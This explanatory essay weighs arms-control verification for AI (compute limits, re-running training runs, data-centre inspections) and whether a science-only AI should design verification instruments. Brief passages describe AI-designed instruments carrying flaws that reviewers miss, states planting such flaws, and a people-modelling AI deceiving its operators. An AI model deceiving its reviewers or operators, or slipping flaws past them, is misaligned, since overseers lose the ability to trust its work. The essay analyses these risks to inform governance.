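Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler measure, which puts chips in groups of 128 with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips can still answer questions, because that sends only text out of the group, but training across many groups is very slow because the groups must exchange corrections to the whole model. If each group could send out a megabyte a second, that would be enough for about 250,000 words or word fragments a second, at four bytes each. Sending the corrections to a model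 with a trillion numbers just once, at one byte per number, would take more than 11 days, and training needs thousands of such exchanges.

If developers could compress the corrections a thousandfold, each exchange would take about 17 minutes, and 10,000 exchanges would take less than four months. So the limit would need a wide margin, or inspectors would have to tighten it as compression improved. Scher and Thiergart think the limit would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, though inspectors would have to enter the buildings and keep monitoring them.

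They estimate that engineers could design and test one version of a more ambitious device, a secure processor fixed beside an AI chip, in less than two years. The processor would sit inside a casing that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. It could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, or control which other chips it connects to. Both sides would have to trust the processor, so the authentication problem of warhead inspections would arise here too.

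A verifier can check a developer's declarations about training by re-running parts of the work. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals. For each stretch of work, it declares the code, the data and the copies at the start and end, then seals the record to prevent later changes. The verifier picks some stretches, repeats the calculation on a trusted computer and checks whether the result matches the copy declared for the end of that stretch.

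The verifier needs to repeat only a small share. Suppose a state makes 50,000 declarations and 500 of them are false. If the verifier checks each declaration with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one false one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or about 99 per cent, for roughly 500 re-runs. The choice has to come after the state has sealed its records, for the same reason that the inspector in the neutron test chooses the detector arrays at random.

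This result depends on the number of false declarations. A state that hid the same violation in 50 larger declarations would face only a 39 per cent chance of being caught, and the verifier would have to check about 9 per cent of declarations to restore the 99 per cent chance. The verifier should therefore sample larger jobs at a higher rate. The checks also have to happen during the run, since a 96-day run would be over long before an annual inspection.

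The calculation also depends on re-runs always exposing false declarations and never rejecting honest ones. If re-runs exposed only half of the false declarations, the 99 per cent would fall to about 92. A re-run can also reject an honest declaration, because AI chips may round numbers slightly differently each time. If this happened in one re-run in a hundred, 500 checks of honest declarations would produce about five false alarms. Baker and colleagues treat controlling this variation as one of the details that would have to be settled for a working system.

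Many of these tools had not yet been built or stress-tested when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. They called for pilot programmes and for outside teams to try to defeat the designs. Until that work is done, figures such as the two-year estimate are informed guesses. Sandia needed 12 months even for a fairly simple neutron counter.

### Checking what a model can do

None of these methods shows whether a model is dangerous. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that nuclear verification works because it depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. They see no equivalent for AI that could reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers can look inside a model to see how it reaches its answers, but their methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence the whole field would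 accept.

The objection applies less to limits on computing, because chips, electricity and network traffic are physical. It is stronger against a ban on AI help with biological weapons, an agreement Amodei would try early, because inspectors would have to find out what information a model can provide and what it will do. Scher and Thiergart describe a way for a foreign evaluator to test a model without copying it. A protected area of the chip runs only code that both sides have approved, and neither side can see the other's secrets. They doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and they think the science of testing models is at an early stage.

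Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too soon for arms control on AI, and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits. The US–China incident channel is one such measure.

### Technologies that states have failed to limit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) looked for patterns in how states had tried to control 24 kinds of military technology. They asked how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one, and how widely armies and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

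| Do military and civilian uses look different? | How widely is it used? | Examples | Prospects for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | Long-range missiles | Good, with many ways to verify |
| No | Narrowly | Nuclear technology | Possible, with intrusive inspections |
| Yes | Widely | Warships, aircraft | Possible, with monitoring from outside or limited access |
| No | Widely | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons | Almost no agreements |

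Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone", and AI seems to belong there. They judge how alike a technology's civilian and military uses look by its physical form, how people develop it, how states deploy it and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. An AI model has no visible form. Companies build it the same way for either use, armies can run it in ordinary data centres, and turning a civilian assistant into a military one may take only new instructions or a little extra training. Banks, hospitals, software companies and armies all use AI, so an inspector who could see everything a large data centre ran would learn far more than whether its owner was keeping an agreement.

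The study does not claim that technology decides the outcome, and some of the failures it cites also have other explanations. For example, it illustrates the dead zone with the superpowers' failed attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons, but by Gleason's account, Washington's refusal had more to do with its plans for missile defence than with monitoring.

Negotiators can also choose to limit something that is easier to verify. SALT I limited launchers because satellites could not count warheads, and an AI agreement could limit large training runs because nobody can watch every use of AI. Those runs need chips that few companies make, in quantities that few organisations own. This would make AI more like nuclear technology, which also has civilian uses but which inspectors can monitor through a small number of plants.

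Nuclear verification methods carry over only partly to AI. A nuclear plant makes one kind of product, while a large AI data centre may train a company's next model and hold thousands of customers' data at the same time. A limit on chips would also miss work that needs few of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Some of that research could be done by a few people working out a better method on paper. Whistleblowers and spies might reveal such work, but measuring power use would not.

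### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that states need not wait for perfect verification tools, because more physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors can count chips by walking through a building, even if the chips cannot report their own location. They think that with enough political will, governments could probably verify many agreements on AI even if they needed those agreements very soon.

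On-site access can replace technology most easily for the checks that reveal least. Counting chips, watching the doors and installing slow outside connections require people on site, but those people don't need to see anyone's code. In Coe and Vaynman's model, these checks would be favourable because they add a lot of detection for little exposure. To re-run work without a trusted data centre or a secure processor, a foreign inspector would need the code, the data and the model itself, which are what AI companies most want to protect. Access can replace technology in that case only if a state accepts the exposure that the technology was supposed to prevent.

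Even a list of chips can reveal information that puts a country at risk. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), considers a world in which rivals restrain each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Such threats work only if each side can see the other's projects, so an inspector's map of data centres would also help a saboteur. Iran has been unwilling to say where its uranium is after two rounds of bombing, which suggests that a government under threat might also be unwilling to provide such a map.

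The agenda lists about 400 research questions, including which computers governments would have to monitor after a halt in AI development. The number of chips grows while this question is unanswered, and each unregistered chip makes the first inventory harder. Scher and Thiergart therefore include tracking existing chips among the tasks that have to start early, along with building trusted data centres and protecting models against theft.

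## Is building verification tools the best use of a science-only AI?

The case for putting a science-only AI to work on verification tools rests on four claims:

1. The AI can do the work without modelling people.
2. The tools help because rivals choose to adopt them, and they give nobody power over anyone else.
3. The lack of such tools is what blocks valuable agreements.
4. No other use of the same AI would be worth more.

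Parts of this argument have been made separately. Kumar and Garrabrant explained why an AI that does not model people would be easier to check, but left open what it should do. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, include treaty verification among nine promising applications of AI. They observe that governments sometimes reject a deal they would all like because none can trust the others to keep it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes the same point about agreements on AI and recommends a dedicated verification project at a US Department of Energy laboratory.

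The argument that combines these four claims is a reconstruction. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't rank verification above their other applications, so the last claim goes beyond what they say. If only that claim is wrong, building the tools could still be a good use of the AI.

### What the AI could do without knowing people

Building verification tools is largely physics and engineering. A better sensor might tell plutonium from a substitute or detect smaller tremors. Better signal separation might distinguish a bomb's xenon from xenon released by a medical isotope factory. With a better material, a seal might be impossible to open and reclose without leaving a mark. A laboratory can test all of these, and the results don't depend on whether people like the design.

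That removes one of Kumar and Garrabrant's doubts about AI without human models, which is that somebody has to turn a vague wish into a precise task that makes no reference to people. This is easier for a detector than for a city's transit system, because a good transit system is one that suits its passengers. "Tell highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium with a circuit of no more than 500 parts" is close to a complete instruction.

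Even seismic data contains information about people. Most of the weak events that Kitov found around Lop Nur occurred in the same part of the day, so an AI trained on such recordings could learn something about miners' working hours. This seems tolerable, since knowing when miners work is very different from knowing how to mislead an engineer, but it shows that an AI's ignorance of people is a matter of degree.

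It is harder to anticipate how someone will cheat without a model of people. One way around this is to assume that an opponent will try anything physics allows. Cryptographers work this way, and so did the physicists who designed the preloaded neutron test for warheads. The physicists calculated a host's best chance of escaping detection without considering what the host was thinking. An AI with no model of people could produce the same kind of result.

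The method covers only the moves the designer has thought of. The Sandia panel thought about how a host might behave and noticed that empty containers could pass the neutron test. A science-only AI might miss such a trick unless someone told it that hosts can lie about what is in a container.

Assuming the worst also produces alarming ways to cheat that no government would attempt. Albert Latter's estimate of how well decoupling could hide a test was several times the measured effect, and American researchers found a suitable cavity much harder to prepare than they had expected. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on the lessons of arms control for AI, describes how opponents of a test ban stressed the most permissive assumptions about decoupling while supporters stressed how hard it would be. A science-only AI could supply many more calculations like Latter's but couldn't judge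 which cheats a real government would risk. Treaty opponents and potential cheats would both welcome the list. Daley wants outside teams to attack proposed systems, but without publishing "an evasion manual".

Humans could supply the missing parts, as they have for every instrument so far. British and Norwegian officials acted as hosts and inspectors in a mock warhead inspection to learn what might go wrong. Former inspectors know where a factory manager would hide something. Game theorists can work out how often to inspect if someone estimates what the other side would gain by cheating. Politicians judge intent, and few people would want any machine to do that.

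So the claim holds if the AI works as an engineer inside a team of people and someone tells it what negotiators need. Even the American weapons laboratories didn't always know this, and an AI that knows nothing about governments would know even less.

### Sensors that can also find targets

Mobile missiles and submarines matter to nuclear deterrence because an enemy can't find them. A country that lost its silos and airfields in a surprise attack could still strike back with these hidden weapons, so the attack would gain the enemy nothing. Gottemoeller (2021), the chief American negotiator of New START, argues in *The Standstill Conundrum* that this protection may disappear.

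Companies are launching networks of small satellites that photograph the same place several times a day and can see through darkness and cloud. AI can sort the pictures quickly enough for military use. Gottemoeller expects Russian and Chinese mobile missiles to lose their concealment in the foreseeable future. She doubted that submarines could be exposed too, until progress in quantum sensors, which measure extremely small physical changes, made her less sure. She guesses that all five main nuclear powers will lose the ability to hide their forces at about the same time, between 2041 and 2046.

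Constant tracking matters because a launcher driving at 50 km/h could be anywhere in a circle whose radius grows by 50 km for each hour it goes unseen.

| Time since the last sighting | Distance the launcher could have travelled | Area to search or attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25 km | 2,000 km² |
| 5 minutes | 4.2 km | 55 km² |
| 1 minute | 0.8 km | 2 km² |

A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and a mobile launcher can move in that time. An attacker with a single picture of the launcher would have to destroy everything within 2,000 square kilometres, but one who could track it and redirect the warhead late in its flight would need to hit only a few square kilometres. Gottemoeller concedes that attacking a large mobile force this way would be extraordinarily difficult, and that defenders would use the same technologies to make better decoys. Governments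 would still plan for such an attack, and might put their hidden missiles on high alert so they could fire them before losing them.

She also points out that the sensors that threaten hidden missiles would improve treaty monitoring. But an inspector needs much less from a sensor than an attacker does. An inspector could count launchers by seeing them all parked in the open on one agreed day. An AI's engineers could therefore favour tools that help count launchers without helping an attacker track them, for instance by releasing pictures late or in low resolution. This works only if the monitored state has some control over the tool, and no state can force another country to delay its own satellite images.

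The table sorts some tools by this difference. The ratings in the last column are a judgement, not a measurement.

| Tool | Does the monitored state have to agree to it? | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Distant seismometers | No | Little |
| Xenon and dust sampling | No | Little |
| Satellites with automated search | No | High, against mobile missiles |
| Submarine-detecting sensors | No | Very high |
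| Warhead detector that hides its measurement | Yes | Low, unless secrets leak |
| Monitors inside AI data centres | Yes | Some, as they show where the data centres are |

The claim about voluntary adoption is true of the last two, which rivals can refuse, but not of Corona, which photographed the Soviet Union without permission and made SALT I possible. Some of the tools with the best historical record, including satellites, were spying tools that didn't need the other side's consent. Seismometers and dust samplers did the same job with little military danger, so they are a better model for the AI to follow.

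Strong states can use even a tool that works only with the host's help against weak ones, as when the UN Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help small groups gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar point about science in general. They doubt that giving everybody, or a few people, a superintelligent system that doesn't hold human values would lead to a good future.

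Gottemoeller suggests that vulnerability might be stable if all the nuclear powers were equally exposed, a condition she calls "transparency parity". She expects risky gaps on the way there. A science-only AI that worked on wide-area sensors for one government would probably widen those gaps, because that government would find the other side's missiles first. Gottemoeller's proposed remedies include an agreement not to target forces held back for retaliation, more exchange of information about them, and limits on some technologies, although she admits that past attempts to control technology are not encouraging.

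### Instruments that an AI designed

If an American AI designed a warhead detector and the United States offered it to Russia, Russian engineers would check it for a part that stores the measurement or a flaw that lets a fake American warhead pass. American officials might worry too, because they would be trusting a design that none of them had worked out.

Vaynman's pessimism about AI in inspections is mainly about software that processes the data. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, she notes that even the state running a neural network can't explain how it reaches its results, so it couldn't reassure its rival if it wanted to. Using AI to design the instrument raises a smaller problem, because the finished instrument need not contain any AI. The circuit that Kowitt and colleagues built from 500 ordinary parts would be just as easy to take apart if an AI had designed it. Pugwash's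 *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a summary of a one-day meeting of 20 specialists, recommends that inspectors and decision-makers be able to understand where the data came from, how the system analysed it and how uncertain the result is. A government could require the AI's designs to meet this standard, even if that made the instruments less sensitive.

Simple parts can still hide a subtle flaw. Kumar and Garrabrant describe how this could happen even if the AI knows nothing about its reviewers. When reviewers reject a flawed design, engineers correct the system and try again, and the process gradually favours designs whose flaws the reviewers don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is much weaker than that from an AI that models its reviewers directly.

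A state that plants flaws on purpose could exploit the same process. If reviewers catch a planted flaw nine times in ten and the state submits 20 flawed designs, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88 per cent. The parties would need to limit the number of submissions and treat a discovered flaw as a serious matter. Each side could also have its own AI examine the other's designs, although two systems trained on the same physics might share the same blind spots. Mathematical proof would help with some parts, because anyone can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. A proof describes an ideal instrument, however, and real ones break down.

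A simple instrument also doesn't prevent a powerful AI from inferring sensitive information from data that a state shares honestly during an inspection. Daley argues that a state must consider what its rival can infer now and what the rival may infer later from stored data with better systems. He writes about AI data centres, where records of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computers are. A science-only AI would be good at this kind of inference, so its existence could make other governments less willing to share data even before it had designed any verification tools.

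Daley describes a possible feedback loop. A state that fears what its rival could infer from shared information shares less, so the rival is less certain about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand closer inspection, which increases the original fear. He concludes that a technically stronger monitoring system can make it harder for rivals to agree.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the inspected state can check what an instrument collected, what the other side kept and what it passed on. A science-only AI might be good at designing channels that allow this. Daley leaves open whether they would work for data centres against a hostile state, and they can't limit what a state learns from its own spies and satellites.

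### Were tools the missing piece?

Daley returns to the early 1963 quarrel over how many inspections a year to allow on Soviet soil. Each side's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) tested whether governments design stronger checks for more dangerous weapons. They scored the verification provisions of 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100, giving the most weight to the number of checks and how far inspectors could go.

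| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START, 1991 | 59 |
| New START, 2010 | 57 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 54 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 49 |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | 36 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 19 |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | 17 |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | 14 |

Agreements on the more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average. Wan and colleagues found many exceptions, which they think the politics of the negotiations explain better than the danger of the weapons does. Germ weapons are very dangerous but have almost no checks, while the Open Skies Treaty covered only observation flights but scored above the average for dangerous weapons. Washington and Moscow wrote the strongest provisions because they had the same reason and ability to demand them.

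The scores depend on weights the team chose, and they measure what each treaty provided for, not what instruments could do. They can't show whether a missing tool prevented a deal. They do show that strong verification doesn't ensure that a treaty lasts, since the INF Treaty and New START have both ended and the United States left the Iran deal in 2018. As Daley puts it, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." The Pugwash summary also says that better tools can't settle political disputes when states are unwilling to co-operate.

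Supporters of the claim can point to limits that governments wanted but couldn't check, such as those on armies between the world wars. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the exposure of secrets prevents a deal, which gives a reason to expect more such cases.

If their model is right, the AI should work on instruments that reveal less, because many governments already have sensors that detect a great deal. A device that proves a warhead is genuine without exposing its design would help more than a sharper camera. It would also be one of the least useful tools to an attacker, so the historical argument and the worry about targeting both support building this kind of device.

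The lack of a verification tool sometimes prevents a deal that politics would otherwise allow, but nobody knows how often. Missing tools have seldom been the only obstacle, so the claim that they are "what blocks" valuable agreements is too strong.

### The part of the wait an AI could shorten

SALT I was signed 14 years after Corona was approved, and the engineering took only two and a half of those years. If an AI had cut that work to three months, the United States would have had its satellite pictures in the spring of 1958, but SALT I would probably still not have been signed until the Soviet Union caught up in missiles.

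The test ban is a better example of where a science-only AI could have helped. The surface-wave comparison that separates earthquakes from explosions came just too late for the Moscow talks of 1963, and having it in 1960 might have changed the argument over inspections. But seismologists then had recordings of few underground explosions, so an AI would have had little data to analyse. It might have found the pattern some months sooner, and the political objections to inspections would still have remained.

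Physical experiments also limit how fast the work can go. Calculation cannot replace a test such as Sterling or the trials on real warheads that the new detectors still need.

Laboratory speed matters most when politics change suddenly, as they did before the INF Treaty, when Sandia finished its neutron detector too late for the signing. An AI that helped engineers build a working prototype within weeks would let negotiators request a tool during the talks instead of guessing years in advance what they might need.

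The prototype would still be new to the other side. Before the CTBT, scientists from rival countries had worked for about two decades on the same monitoring system in the Group of Scientific Experts. Daley thinks joint testing should start before governments fix their positions, but an agreement on AI can't wait twenty years. He proposes short cycles of shared trials that the parties can revise, perhaps unofficial at first. Baker and colleagues likewise worry that policymakers will otherwise have to choose among a few untried options.

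An AI could help between trials by finding faults. It couldn't replace the scientists at the trials, because the trials are partly for people on each side to convince themselves.

### Medicine, energy, pathogens and alignment

Other uses of the same AI don't need two rivals to act together. The table compares five uses, and its entries are broad judgements.

| Use | Who has to adopt it | What would slow it down | Main possible harm |
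|---|---|---|---|
| Verification tools | Rival governments, usually together | Joint testing and politics | Sensors that find targets, leaked secrets |
| Medicine | Doctors and patients | Trials in people | Knowledge that also helps to make poisons |
| Energy | Companies and governments, one at a time | Building plants and power lines | Some nuclear technology also helps to make bombs |
| Defences against pathogens | Hospitals, laboratories and governments, one at a time | Tests on living things | Research that also helps to design a pathogen |
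| Alignment research | A few AI companies | Understanding systems that know people | Faster progress in AI generally |

A country can stockpile a vaccine or build a power station even if its rivals refuse to, so adoption is easier for these uses. But they are not necessarily faster. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect AI to automate some work slowly, and Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the example of experiments that run at the speed of biology. Researchers can test a new physics instrument a hundred times in the time it takes to test a drug once.

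Defences against pathogens may be the strongest competitor to verification tools. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest screening systems that stop people from ordering the parts of a dangerous virus, and surveillance that notices an outbreak early enough to contain it. Like verification tools, these defences guard against disaster, and they can start working before any treaty exists. Screening still needs broad adoption, because a buyer turned away by one supplier can try another.

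A science-only AI is poorly suited to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The 2020 proposal for STEM AI describes this as a serious weakness. An AI that is safe because it never thinks about people can't help much in teaching another AI what people want. It might make matters worse if its discoveries made advanced AI easier to build without making it safer. The proposal suggests copying a human brain in software as a possible workaround, but that seems a strange task for a system meant to know nothing about humans.

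Whether building verification tools is the best use of the AI depends on a few quantities that nobody knows. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a missing tool is the real obstacle to some agreement, and a 30 per cent chance that the rivals would then adopt the tool. Building it has a 6 per cent chance of leading to the agreement. If a new medicine has a 60 per cent chance of working and reaching patients, the agreement would have to be worth at least ten times as much as the medicine to justify building the tool instead.

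An agreement that noticeably cut the risk of nuclear war would easily pass that test, while one that trimmed two large arsenals might not. The medicine also has buyers, so companies might have developed it a few years later anyway. In that case the AI only brought it forward, and counting that as a fifth of the medicine's full value lowers the bar from ten times to two. Verification tools have almost no customers except governments, so fewer people would build them without the AI.

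This is close to Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's general argument. They expect the market to produce most useful AI applications soon after they become possible, but to leave gaps where there is less money to make or few people have imagined the product. Filling a gap might bring an application forward by months or even years. They think even a small speedup could matter a great deal while AI is improving quickly, because a protective tool could then arrive before the danger it guards against.

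To do this, they recommend collecting specialised data, writing tests that score an AI's work automatically, directing computing power to chosen problems and preparing customers to use the result. For verification, the data might be recordings of chemical explosions of known size and location, and the tests might score detector designs on simulated warheads.

They argue that speeding up a good application needs no one's permission, whereas slowing down a bad one often requires agreement. This advantage is weaker for verification tools than for most of their examples, because a country can build a warhead detector alone but needs another country's cooperation to use it.

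Forethought's paper makes an argument and reports no experiment. Its appendices answer several objections, including that faster applications might speed up AI in general, that market investment might soon have achieved the same thing, and that rapid change might make the work obsolete. Forethought replies that the effect on general progress would often be small, that a boost can be worthwhile if it arrives at a crucial moment, and that data sets tend to outlast tools built for one model.

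They want about 30 per cent of the people who work on existential risk to focus on AI applications. One broadly sympathetic reader put the figure closer to 5 per cent, arguing that companies would build most forecasting and negotiation tools anyway and that specialists should concentrate on automating safety research. One of the two replied that whoever leads in AI will want safety research as well, so the same objection applies to it. The objection seems weaker for verification than for negotiation software, which companies could also sell for mergers.

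### What a restricted AI would add in 2026

When Kumar and Garrabrant wrote in 2019, AI that could do useful science was mostly still in the future. General-purpose systems now do research, and they also know a great deal about people. They could help design a detector and also play the part of a cheating factory manager. Proponents of a science-only AI would have to justify its narrower knowledge.

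Scientific papers are written by people, often to persuade a referee, so an AI trained on them might learn to model people. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to do this than one trained on human text and video. But an AI that had never read a paper would have to rediscover much of physics, and one trained only on equations and measurements would probably lag behind general-purpose rivals for years. Some AI safety researchers therefore think that advanced systems will model people regardless, and that it is better to learn to cope with this.

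Restricting an AI to science helps most when people have to trust a design they can't fully check. Two rival governments need the independent check that Kumar and Garrabrant describe even more than the engineers of a transit system do. But they could rely on it only if each believed the AI really was science-only, so its owner would have to prove what went into its training. That would mean re-running parts of the training or admitting inspectors to the data centre, and nobody has finished building the verification tools for either.

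If an instrument is simple enough for both sides to take apart, they do not need to trust its designer, so a general-purpose AI could have designed it just as well. Restricting the AI to science matters more for complicated instruments, but rivals are least likely to accept those from any designer. The strongest remaining reason for a science-only AI may be the safety of its operators, since a system without a model of them would be worse at deceiving them.
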